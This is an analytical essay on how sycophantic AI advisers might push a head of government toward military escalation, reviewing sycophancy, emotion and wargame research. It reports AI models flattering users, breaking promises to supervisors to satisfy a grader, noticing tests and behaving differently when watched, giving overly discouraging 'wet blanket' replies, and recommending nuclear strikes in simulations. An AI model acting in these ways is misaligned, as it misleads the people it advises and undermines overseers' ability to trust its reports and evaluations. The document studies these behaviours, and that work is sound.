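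Unlike a paid rater, the person who clicks a thumbs-up button is usually the one whose opinion is at stake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that the preference for agreement is strongest in that situation, because people who share a misconception will tend to reward replies that repeat it. They haven't tested this, but the GPT-4o episode fits it. A private assistant that learned from a head of government's own ratings would have the same weakness.

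User approval also misled OpenAI when it checked the update before launch. The users who tried it seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision.

This is the company's own early assessment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted three months later that OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged independent verification. The speed of the correction is somewhat encouraging, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users who could notice the problem, and the sycophancy was blatant. A model that served one president and left out inconvenient precedents might go uncorrected for much longer.

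### Pleasing the user and pleasing the grader

A model trained on rewards might learn to please the user or whatever grades its answers. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary use because graders usually reward what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version further on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, to teach it that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that required it to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but that it could finish only by breaking the promise.

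A version from late in the run broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. In tests of trivial coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to grow during training relative to those of users and leadership. The influence of users' preferences relative to leadership's changed much less.

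These versions of o3 were not commercial products, and nearly all the tests involved coding. Højmark and colleagues say that a model might do what satisfies users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only on tasks that resemble its training. The private-grader test by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad barely changed how much models deferred, so their deference doesn't look much like an attempt to please either users or graders.

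The distinction matters for a president because the two kinds of model would fail differently. A model that aims to please users will tend to support the strike because the president wants it. One that aims to please graders will give whatever answer it expects to score well. That could be agreement if its developer trained it on thumbs-up clicks, or a stern warning if its developer penalised sycophancy. The developer could correct the second model by changing the grader, but the model might then be frank only while it expected to be graded.

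### Cues a leader would supply

Whatever a model has learned to please, it needs some sign of what the person wants to hear, and leaders supply plenty of signs.

The most obvious cue for agreement is a stated opinion. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording of that opinion matters. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote 40 yes-or-no questions without clear answers, on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They turned each question into ten statements that varied in how certain they sounded, whether they affirmed or denied the idea, and whether the speaker was "I" or "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then replied, and two AI models scored the replies for sycophancy.

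Replies to the questions scored close to zero. Replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher, and the scores rose as the wording went from plain statement to "I believe" to "I am convinced". Using the first person also raised the scores. An angry president might naturally begin with "I am convinced that they torpedoed our ship", which is close to the worst possible opening by this measure.

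A user's tone also affects how often models agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite sycophancy, some from users who welcomed disagreement and some from users who had signalled that they did not want it. The models agreed inappropriately 14 per cent of the time with the first group and 34 per cent of the time with the second. If this carries over to crises, AI advisers will be least likely to challenge leaders who discourage disagreement, who are the ones who most need it.

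Information an assistant has stored about the user can also increase agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. An assistant that has worked with a president for a year could hold far more than a paragraph, including every earlier complaint about the neighbouring country, but the experiment used invented people and did not test how real stored memories affect agreement.

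Higher stakes did not consistently reduce sycophancy. In *Ask Don't Tell*, models were less sycophantic about medical and mental-health topics than about hobbies, perhaps because developers take more care with those topics. But the profile had almost the same effect on high-stakes messages as on medium-stakes ones. Neither experiment included military decisions, so they don't show whether models are as sycophantic in a crisis as in everyday conversation.

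A head of government's staff may write the assistant's system prompt. By OpenAI's account, the few lines it changed on Sunday night removed much of the harm before it replaced the model. A loyal aide could make the assistant more sycophantic without meaning to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for pleasant-sounding values, with no mention of sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

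They then trained copies of a small Llama model on criteria for 20 such values, and other copies on criteria for the opposite values. The copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, against 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites. The effect is modest, and they had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. For 20 values chosen at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment also tested training, not system prompts, but a press secretary might well write an instruction like "be supportive of the president", and it could have a similar effect on a model.

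### Reducing it, and what that costs

One remedy is to collect better preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and checking that the data don't reward agreement in cases that call for correction. Changing the reward model's input can also help. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it, and the replies it then picked were consistently less sycophantic.

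A developer can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the worked example, this penalty is 0.20, equal to the raters' bias, and the model still agrees with mistaken users 30 per cent of the time, as it did when training began. They did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

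Penalising agreement with false beliefs requires someone to know which beliefs are false, and on the night of the sinking nobody could have said whether the president's belief was true. A developer might use a cruder method and penalise all agreement. With a penalty of 0.40 and β = 10, training would cut the odds of agreement to less than a seventh of their starting value. Other things being equal, it would do so whether the president had a sonar recording of a torpedo or only a hunch.

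Some attempts to reduce sycophancy seem to go too far. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), which is about adjusting a model's internal features, includes sample outputs that call a yes-or-no question "bland, even insipid" and tell a user "Even you should know this by now". A president who got that reply would probably stop consulting the model.

Commercial models show a milder version of the same drawback. In the system card released with Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Sonnet 5 also still deferred to users far more often than Claude Opus 5 did in the experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad.

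Users may resist even a well-judged correction. *Position* notes that people complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold. It proposes letting users choose the assistant's role: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator, or a coach that challenges them and briefly gives its reasons. This respects the user's authority, which matters when the user is an elected leader, but a leader who dislikes argument can choose the concierge. *Position* also proposes rewarding models for later results, such as less regret, but admits that these are much harder to measure than a click. The results of a strike might take months to appear, and nobody could say how much one reply had contributed.

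The cheapest remedies change only what the model reads. A system prompt can tell it to disagree, as in one that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used for comparison, which has the model treat users' claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree". Dubois and colleagues tested a simple instruction not to be sycophantic against a different approach, in which a model first turns the user's statement into a question. These are their estimates for messages that were not questions, on a statistical scale where a higher number means more sycophancy:

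| Treatment | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The same model rewrites the message as a question, then answers | 0.16 |
| A second model rewrites the message, and the first sees only the question | −0.55 |

Rewriting the user's message worked better than the instruction, and it worked best when the answering model never saw the original. This is nearly true by construction, since a model can hardly defer to an opinion it hasn't received, but it is also why the method is attractive. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less than rewriting, and less than the plain instruction. The summary that accompanies the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* adds that the tests used single messages, while real conversations run over many turns. The tests therefore don't show what happens when a president dislikes the first answer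 and argues with it.

A second model or an aide could turn the president's request into a neutral question in this way, but the rewrite could lose something the adviser needs. It should remove only the verdict, keeping any genuine intercept and the president's willingness to accept losses to hold the reef. That takes judgement. It also requires a leader who lets someone else rephrase the question, which depends more on how the office works than on the model.

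### Developers' written rules and their tests

Developers already tell their models not to be sycophantic. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, contained the words "don't be sycophantic" while GPT-4o was being sycophantic. According to the version Georgetown Law quoted in July 2025, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the assistant should not change its position solely to agree, though it may acknowledge why the user holds a view. On matters of judgement, it should act as a "firm sounding board" and explain its reasoning. The staff paper that the president received would have broken these rules.

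In its constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, Anthropic likewise asks Claude to give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, and to point out when a course of action seems mistaken while respecting the person's right to decide. A good civil servant does much the same. An adviser that behaved this way would tell the president once, clearly, that the evidence does not yet show an attack, and the president would still be free to order the strike.

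The GPT-4o update showed that a written rule has little effect if training rewards the opposite behavior, so it matters what developers test. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 reports on sycophancy, wet-blanket responses and how well the model keeps to the constitution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) tracks what it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade it. It also warns that observing no failures in testing does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

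That warning applies to sycophancy scores too. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In one transcript selected by Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's preferences and the users' as a test, and wrote the code that users would prefer. A model that detects a sycophancy test could pass it in the same way and still be sycophantic towards a real president. To find out what advice the president would get, testers should therefore use the president's own system, with the stored profile and the staff's instructions in place, and messages that read as if someone had typed them in anger in the middle of the night.

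## Anger, overconfidence and reluctance to concede

How much harm an assistant does by echoing a leader's view depends on what that view is. A president who leans towards force is often angry, too sure of winning or unwilling to give ground. Researchers have studied each of these tendencies for decades, though mostly in students and survey respondents and seldom in leaders who command armed forces. Some of the classic findings held up only partly when other researchers repeated the experiments.

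### Anger

*Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006) describes anger as a sense of having been wronged, combined with certainty about what happened, blame for another person, and a feeling that one can still do something about it. People who are unsure what caused a loss are more likely to feel fear. Nobody yet knows what sank the patrol ship, so an angry president would feel more certain than the navy's evidence justifies.

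The best-known evidence concerns the attacks of 11 September 2001. Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They measured the emotions people already had and made some of them more fearful or angrier. Fear led people to estimate higher risks and plan more precautions, while anger had the opposite effect. Angry people also supported tougher policies than frightened people did, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003).

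Lerner and Tiedens explain that angry people can expect bad things to happen and still expect to prevail. An angry president might therefore think that the neighbour is likely to attack again and that a strike is likely to succeed, and both beliefs favour striking. Baruch Fischhoff, who worked on the 2003 study, warned officials in Medical News Today (2005) that if they let themselves become angry they "may exaggerate the probability of success in anti-terror programs".

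An echoing answer would state that the neighbour murdered thirty-one sailors because it expected no reply, and that the navy can destroy the fuel depot at the base by dawn with little risk. An angry president would be a poor judge of that answer, especially if it were written as a fluent, indignant staff paper. In experiments that Lerner and Tiedens review, angry people paid less attention to the quality of an argument and more to superficial cues, and they found arguments about infuriating events more persuasive than arguments about sad ones.

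The evidence that anger makes people more optimistic and willing to take risks is mixed. *Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) reported that angry people made more optimistic estimates and riskier choices than fearful people. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of its four experiments with 780 Americans in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*. After adjusting for fear and happiness, they found that people prone to anger were more willing to take risks and more optimistic about good events, but more pessimistic about bad events, such as a car accident. Without the adjustment, people prone to anger were slightly less optimistic overall, with a correlation of −0.15, probably because they also tended to be fearful and unhappy. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the fourth experiment, in which Lerner and Keltner had made people angry, so their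 results apply more to leaders who are prone to anger than to leaders angered by a recent event, such as the loss of a ship.

The kind of risk also matters. In *Emotion, Decision, and Risk* (Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez, 2012), angry people choosing for real money took more risks than fearful people when a lottery decided the outcome, but fewer when it depended on what another person did. War is mostly the second kind of risk, but it isn't obvious which way this would push the president. Anger might make the president less willing to bet that the neighbour will absorb a strike without retaliating, but also less willing to trust the neighbour to take part honestly in a joint inquiry.

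Anger can also be useful. Lerner told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that whether risk-taking turns out well "depends entirely on the situation", and that her studies were designed to reward risk-taking. If the neighbour did torpedo the ship, expecting the president to do nothing, a reputation for hitting back even when it does the country some harm might protect the next patrol ship. But if a mine sank the ship, the same strike would teach the neighbour only that it can be attacked even when it shows restraint.

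### Overconfidence

A leader is overconfident when he or she rates the chance of success higher than the evidence supports. War is costly, so two rational states should usually prefer a bargain that reflects their relative strength. *Fortune Favours the Bold* presents overconfidence as one explanation for why states sometimes fight anyway, since it can make such a bargain impossible.

Suppose the reef is worth 100 to each state, the winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If both leaders think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 40. If each leader thinks their own side has a 65 per cent chance of winning, each expects 65 − 10 = 55, and no division of 100 can give both sides that much.

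A small increase in both leaders' confidence could rule out a deal. If both start with an estimate of 55 per cent, each insists on at least 45 per cent, which leaves room for agreement. If each leader's assistant raised that estimate by ten points, no deal would satisfy both.

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues had about 200 volunteers play the leaders of fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds, and asked them beforehand how well they expected to do compared with the other players. On average people expected to do better than they did, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. This doesn't prove that confidence causes attacks, since someone who already means to attack may overstate their chances. The volunteers also had far less to lose than a head of government.

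An assistant that echoes a president's expectation of an easy victory would say that the navy's longer-range missiles make a strike likely to succeed, and would not mention the neighbour's submarines. Asking what would have to go right for the strike to work might bring up the submarines.

Overconfidence sometimes helps a state. *Fortune Favours the Bold* describes a simulation that Johnson later built with two colleagues, in which states that overrated their own strength came to outnumber states that judged it accurately. The overconfident states gained territory by trying for it more often, while more cautious ones passed up fights they would probably have won. This helped the bold states, but the world as a whole had more wars. Overconfidence can also help a state defend itself. In the early summer of 1940 Winston Churchill's hopes for Britain, and for American help, went well beyond what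 the evidence then supported, and few people now think he should have sought terms with Hitler.

### Reluctance to concede

Some leaders hold on to a position even when giving it up would leave the country better off. One possible reason is escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. This can happen with or without force. A government may order a second strike because the first one failed, or it can keep up a useless blockade for years without firing a shot.

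Barry Staw (1976) ran the classic test of this idea in *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy*. Business students played an executive funding a company's two divisions. Some chose which division received a first $10 million, while others inherited that choice. They all then learned how the funded division had done and split another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had done badly gave the same division about $13 million more. The other groups gave it between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

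Later attempts to replicate this finding had mixed results. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no sign of the effect among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising division. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. So having ordered one failed strike may not, by itself, make a president want another.

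James Fearon (1994) described a political reason for leaders not to concede in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses standing at home, because voters and rivals see a humiliation. In Fearon's model this loss, which political scientists call an audience cost, grows as a public confrontation goes on. The prospect of this loss makes threats more believable, since an opponent can see that the leader would suffer for bluffing. It can also trap both leaders, because after a while each would lose more by conceding than by fighting. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) replied in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to trap themselves, and that voters care more about whether a policy was wise than whether it matched an earlier threat.

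An adviser should treat the two reasons differently. The money and lives already lost are gone whatever the president does next, so they are not a reason to continue. The president can reasonably consider a future loss of support at home, however. An answer that echoed the president would conflate the two, and might argue that withdrawing from the reef would betray the dead and end the president's career. A better answer would disregard past losses, estimate the likely loss of support, and look for a concession that the president could defend in public, such as a joint inquiry. Agreeable chatbots can make people less willing to repair a private quarrel, but a dispute between states is very different.

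An assistant could also make conceding harder without changing the president's mind. If it drafts a televised speech promising that the navy will never leave the reef, and the president delivers it, then by Fearon's reasoning a withdrawal will do the president more political damage than it would have before the speech.

Refusing to concede was sound strategy in Berlin in 1948. When the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to the western half of the city, the United States and Britain supplied it by air rather than withdrawing or forcing their way through with troops. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

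### An AI adviser to an executive who won't let go

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In one version, the model was a financial consultant to a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. The vice-president described a plan for the next $20 million and asked for advice. When the plan was to reinvest in a failing division, the model backed the plan in 0 of 500 trials, so the true rate is very unlikely to be above about 0.6 per cent. If o4-mini had simply echoed the vice-president, it should have backed the plan often.

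The other results from this version are harder to read:

| Results of the first investment | Vice-president's plan | Reported "support" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Reinvest in the same division | 5.6% |
| Good | Switch to the other division | 85.8% |
| Bad | Reinvest in the same division | 0% |
| Bad | Switch to the other division | 12.6% |

Barkett and colleagues sometimes describe these numbers as support for the vice-president's plan and sometimes as support for reinvesting. If they mean support for the plan, the model usually opposed moving money out of a failing division and usually favoured moving it out of a successful one. That would be strange advice, and the zero might reflect a general reluctance to endorse anything after bad results. If they mean support for reinvesting, the model was far more likely to favour reinvesting in a successful division when the vice-president wanted to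 move money out of it, which looks like contrariness. The plan in the row with the zero was to reinvest, so the model did not back it on either reading. But the table as a whole is weak evidence that the model gave good independent advice.

The prompt may also have helped. In the trials with bad results, it included a statement that senior management was watching closely because of concerns about earlier spending. A sycophantic model could therefore have rejected the plan to please management. A president has no senior management, so an assistant that the president consults alone would get no such hint.

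The model also didn't favor its own failed choice when it made the investments itself. After choosing a division that then failed, it gave that division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million, slightly less than the $5.18 million it gave when it had inherited the choice. Staw's students had given more when the failed choice was their own.

Two further versions produced very different behaviour. In one, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment. Barkett and colleagues report that the pair put more money into it in 46.2 per cent of trials when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99.2 per cent when they decided as equals. These figures need some caution because the paper's averages for the share of the money are inconsistent. It gives 0.462 and 0.992 for the two groups, but 0.487 for all the pairs, which can't be right if the group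 averages are. The group averages match the escalation rates exactly, so someone may have entered the rates in the wrong column.

In the last version, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years, owned stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69 per cent of $50 million, and at least 60 per cent in nearly every trial. This may be less irrational than it looks, because the executive stood to gain from propping up the division. There was also no comparison group without the personal pressures, and the model was playing the executive rather than advising one. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about a system prompt that casts an assistant as the president's loyal companion of many years, with a shared stake in the president's reputation.

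The experiment covered only investments, and o4-mini is several generations old. A model also has better grounds to disagree when it has a profit-and-loss record than when a ship has sunk and no one knows why. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that an AI adviser will support any failing policy its principal is attached to.

### Sycophants also echo doves

A sycophantic assistant would make doves more dovish as well as hawks more hawkish, so the two effects might cancel out. If they did, the fifth premise, that the change in judgement makes escalation more likely, would not hold on average.

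Suppose two states are in a crisis and each leader is equally likely to be a hawk or a dove. Each leader has an AI adviser, with which a hawk escalates 60 per cent of the time and a dove 20 per cent, so each state escalates 40 per cent of the time overall. If the two leaders' leanings are unrelated, both states escalate 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the time. The result would be the same if both advisers were neutral and every leader escalated 40 per cent of the time.

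The cancellation depends on the leanings being unrelated and evenly split:

| Advisers and leaders | Both states escalate | At least one escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral advisers | 16% | 64% |
| Echoing advisers, leanings unrelated | 16% | 64% |
| Echoing advisers, leanings always match | 20% | 60% |
| Echoing advisers, leanings always opposed | 12% | 68% |
| Echoing advisers, leanings unrelated, 80% of leaders hawks | 27% | 77% |

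When leanings match, half of all crises have two hawks, who both escalate 36 per cent of the time, and half have two doves, who both do so 4 per cent of the time. The average is 20 per cent. More generally, the chance that both escalate is

r² + ρ × q(1 − q) × g²

where r is each state's overall rate of escalation, q is the share of leaders who are hawks, g is the gap between the rates for hawks and doves, and ρ is the correlation between the two leaders' leanings. The second term disappears if the leanings are unrelated or if the advisers treat hawks and doves alike.

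Matching leanings can raise or lower the risk of war, depending on how wars start. They raise it from 16 to 20 per cent if a war needs two sides that keep responding to each other, but lower it slightly, from 64 to 60 per cent, if one attack is enough, because matching concentrates the hawks in fewer crises.

A crisis may well increase the share of hawks, which raises both figures. Lerner and Tiedens report that anger was the most common emotion among Americans after the attacks of 2001, and still was a year later. The sinking, in which thirty-one sailors died, could have the same effect on the president's country, and the accusation of murder could anger the neighbour. Leaders may be calmer than their citizens, or just better at hiding their anger. But hawks and doves seem unlikely to stay evenly balanced that night.

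The calculation also treats a crisis as one decision, but a leader makes several and usually brings the same leaning to each. If a war begins only when one state escalates three times in a row, the chance with a neutral adviser is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent. With an echoing adviser it is 21.6 per cent for a hawk and 0.8 per cent for a dove, which averages 11.2 per cent. Sycophancy therefore raises the risk by three-quarters, even though hawks and doves are equally common and the other state's leader plays no part.

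Real advisers may not affect hawks and doves equally either. An adviser that led hawks to escalate 60 per cent of the time but left doves at 40 per cent would raise the chance that both sides escalate to 25 per cent. If it instead left hawks at 40 per cent and reassured doves enough to bring them down to 20 per cent, that chance would fall to 9 per cent. A developer that trains its model to be wary of violence might produce an adviser more like the second.

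None of these figures includes wars that a dove might fail to prevent because of false reassurance. That possibility makes sycophancy more worrying overall, but it weakens the case for worrying mainly about hawks.

### Do common biases favour hawks?

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won a Nobel prize for work on judgement, and Jonathan Renshon argued in *Why Hawks Win* (2007) that human psychology already favours hawks. They listed the biases that decades of research had found and concluded that all of them would push a leader in a conflict towards hawkish views. These included overconfidence and the tendency to attribute an opponent's hostile acts to its character rather than its circumstances. That tendency would lead the president to see malice in a fleet movement that the neighbour considers defensive.

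Another was the tendency to discount an offer because of who makes it. In one experiment they cite, Jewish Israelis thought less of a peace plan written by their own government when they believed it came from the Palestinians. People also gamble to avoid a certain loss. Offered a choice between losing $890 for sure and a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000, most take the gamble, although it loses $900 on average. A leader who is losing a war may fight on for the same reason.

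If Kahneman and Renshon are right, the symmetry objection is much weaker. An adviser that judged the evidence independently would remove some of leaders' bias toward escalation, which an adviser that echoed every leader would preserve.

Their list is open to several objections. Laboratory biases are tendencies in individuals, and groups of advisers may or may not dampen them. The effect of a bias can also depend on how a leader sees the situation. Jack Levy had pointed out in *Prospect Theory and International Relations* (1992) that the theory behind the gambling example depends on what people count as a loss, which is hard to establish in a real crisis. Fighting looks attractive to a president who thinks of the reef as something the country already holds, because withdrawing feels like a loss, but a president who wants to keep the peace would see a strike as putting it at risk. People also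 have a well-known bias towards leaving things as they are, which would often favour doing nothing.

Johnson makes a different criticism in *Strategic Instincts* (2020). He accepts that the biases exist but argues that they can serve states well, and that leaders sometimes do badly without them. His examples include British appeasement in the 1930s, when Neville Chamberlain would have done better if he had attributed Hitler's behaviour to his character. Kahneman and Renshon had also written that hawks are not always wrong, and gave the same decade as an example. But even if a hawkish bias would have been useful against Hitler, an adviser that echoed a leader's bias would do so whether or not the opponent was like him.

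It seems plausible that more biases push leaders towards force than away from it, though the claim that every bias favours hawks is probably too strong. Even a modest imbalance would matter. If biases and anger made 60 per cent of leaders hawks instead of half, the two echoing advisers in the calculation would produce escalation on both sides about 19 per cent of the time, nearly as often as if the leaders' leanings always matched.

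## What AI models recommend in simulated crises

The second premise of the argument is that assistants still lean towards the user's view when the user is an angry, overconfident or unyielding leader in a crisis. Since 2024 researchers have asked language models to make hundreds of thousands of decisions in simulated crises, often with alarming results. None of these studies tested for sycophancy, which would require changing the leader's stated opinion while keeping the scenario and the model's role the same. Some changed the scenario instead, for example by adding a deadline, and others changed the role, such as the country the model was advising.

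### Early wargames

Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, every model escalated, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base, the only model without human-feedback training, was the worst. The training that probably makes assistants agreeable may therefore also make them less likely to escalate, though this is a single comparison.

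*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly shifted the models' answers. Neither study looked at whether a model's advice followed the opinion of the leader it advised.

### Models playing the leaders

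In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. The countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 options: eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender; a return to pre-crisis positions; and 21 steps of pressure or force, from a formal protest to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw descriptions of the options but not their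 scores, which ran from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. At the nuclear levels, the simulation sometimes randomly raised an action by one to three steps to imitate accidents.

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of games, and the level of threats against cities in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated a lesser move by GPT-5.2 to that level. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

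GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against another model. With one, it reached tactical nuclear use every time and won six of eight. Its median peak score rose from 175, which represents moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which falls between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a last warning before a strategic strike.

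The deadline may not explain the whole effect, because the games with deadlines also used different stories, including one in which the enemy was about to launch a first strike and one in which it planned to overthrow the government. Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the deadline's influence from the story's. But if deadlines do have this effect, a president could trigger it without expressing any opinion, just by telling the model that there are ten minutes left to decide.

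In roughly 650 choices, the models never picked any of the eight concessions available to them. The most accommodating option they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they picked 45 times. When they eased off, they used less force but gave nothing up. Payne suggests that training may have left models able to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

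The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. The rules didn't reward a settlement. The briefings also included warnings against backing down. In one scenario, allies had said they would reconsider their commitments if the leader appeared weak. The models could have tried a symbolic concession, which would have given up very little territory, but they had little to gain from it. The result seems to be better evidence that models follow a hawkish briefing than that they can't concede.

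That is some cause for concern, since a president's prompt also serves as a briefing. But the scenarios presented the consequences of weakness as fact and cast the models as the leaders, so a model that acted on them was not deferring to a leader's opinion.

Each side in these games came with a character profile of its leader, which was the closest thing to a leader's leaning. One leader was cautious and deliberative, and the other was dramatic and willing to take risks. Payne reports that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, which suggests that the profiles did not dominate its choices. This is only weak evidence against sycophancy, because playing a hawkish leader is a different task from advising one, and the two sides also had different weapons.

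### Models as advisers

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to the president's situation by telling each model that it was an adviser. The researchers, at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, or stopping other states from acquiring them. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

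In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend avoiding escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of responses that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these responses recommended only threatening nuclear use. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

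On average, models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. In an earlier benchmark of foreign-policy decisions, which Jensen also led, models had been most aggressive on behalf of the United States and Britain, so the difference between countries may depend on the questions or the models. It is also not necessarily a bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war, and a good adviser would take that into account.

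The models also gave inconsistent answers. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency could help a leader who wants to escalate, even if the model is not sycophantic. Suppose a model recommends a strike one time in five, regardless of who asks. A president who asks in five separate conversations has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one recommendation to strike, and may show the cabinet only that one.

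In one version of each escalation scenario, Jensen and colleagues added a warning that the country's survival was at stake, followed by a sentence such as "Some decision makers are advocating for using a strategic nuclear strike." Together these raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models did not change significantly. Because the two sentences always appeared together, it is unclear whether the threat or the advocacy had the effect. The advocates were also unnamed officials, while a sycophantic adviser would presumably defer most to the person asking.

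Most models' scores hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring, but this comparison counted only nuclear options. A model that switched from restraint to a conventional attack would have kept the same score, and a conventional attack is what the president has in mind on the night of the sinking.

The scenarios about arms control and acquiring nuclear weapons always included an official's opinion. In one, "some domestic officials" worried that building a bomb would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. There was no version without such an opinion, so its effect can't be estimated. Models advised against acquiring nuclear weapons about 99 per cent of the time, and they might have done so without the officials' worries.

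Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, assigned nine models the role of strategic adviser to a country in a board game and told each one that "your leadership expects you to WIN". The country had nuclear weapons ready to launch, its opponent could not retaliate, and the model had one decision left to make. When the country was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, whether or not the country needed to.

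The main experiment varied the language of the prompt and how badly the country needed to launch, but it kept the sentence about winning in every prompt. Some of those launches may therefore have been sycophantic, giving the leadership what it wanted. They may equally have resulted from the rules, under which launching guaranteed victory with no penalty, and the prompt did not mention civilians.

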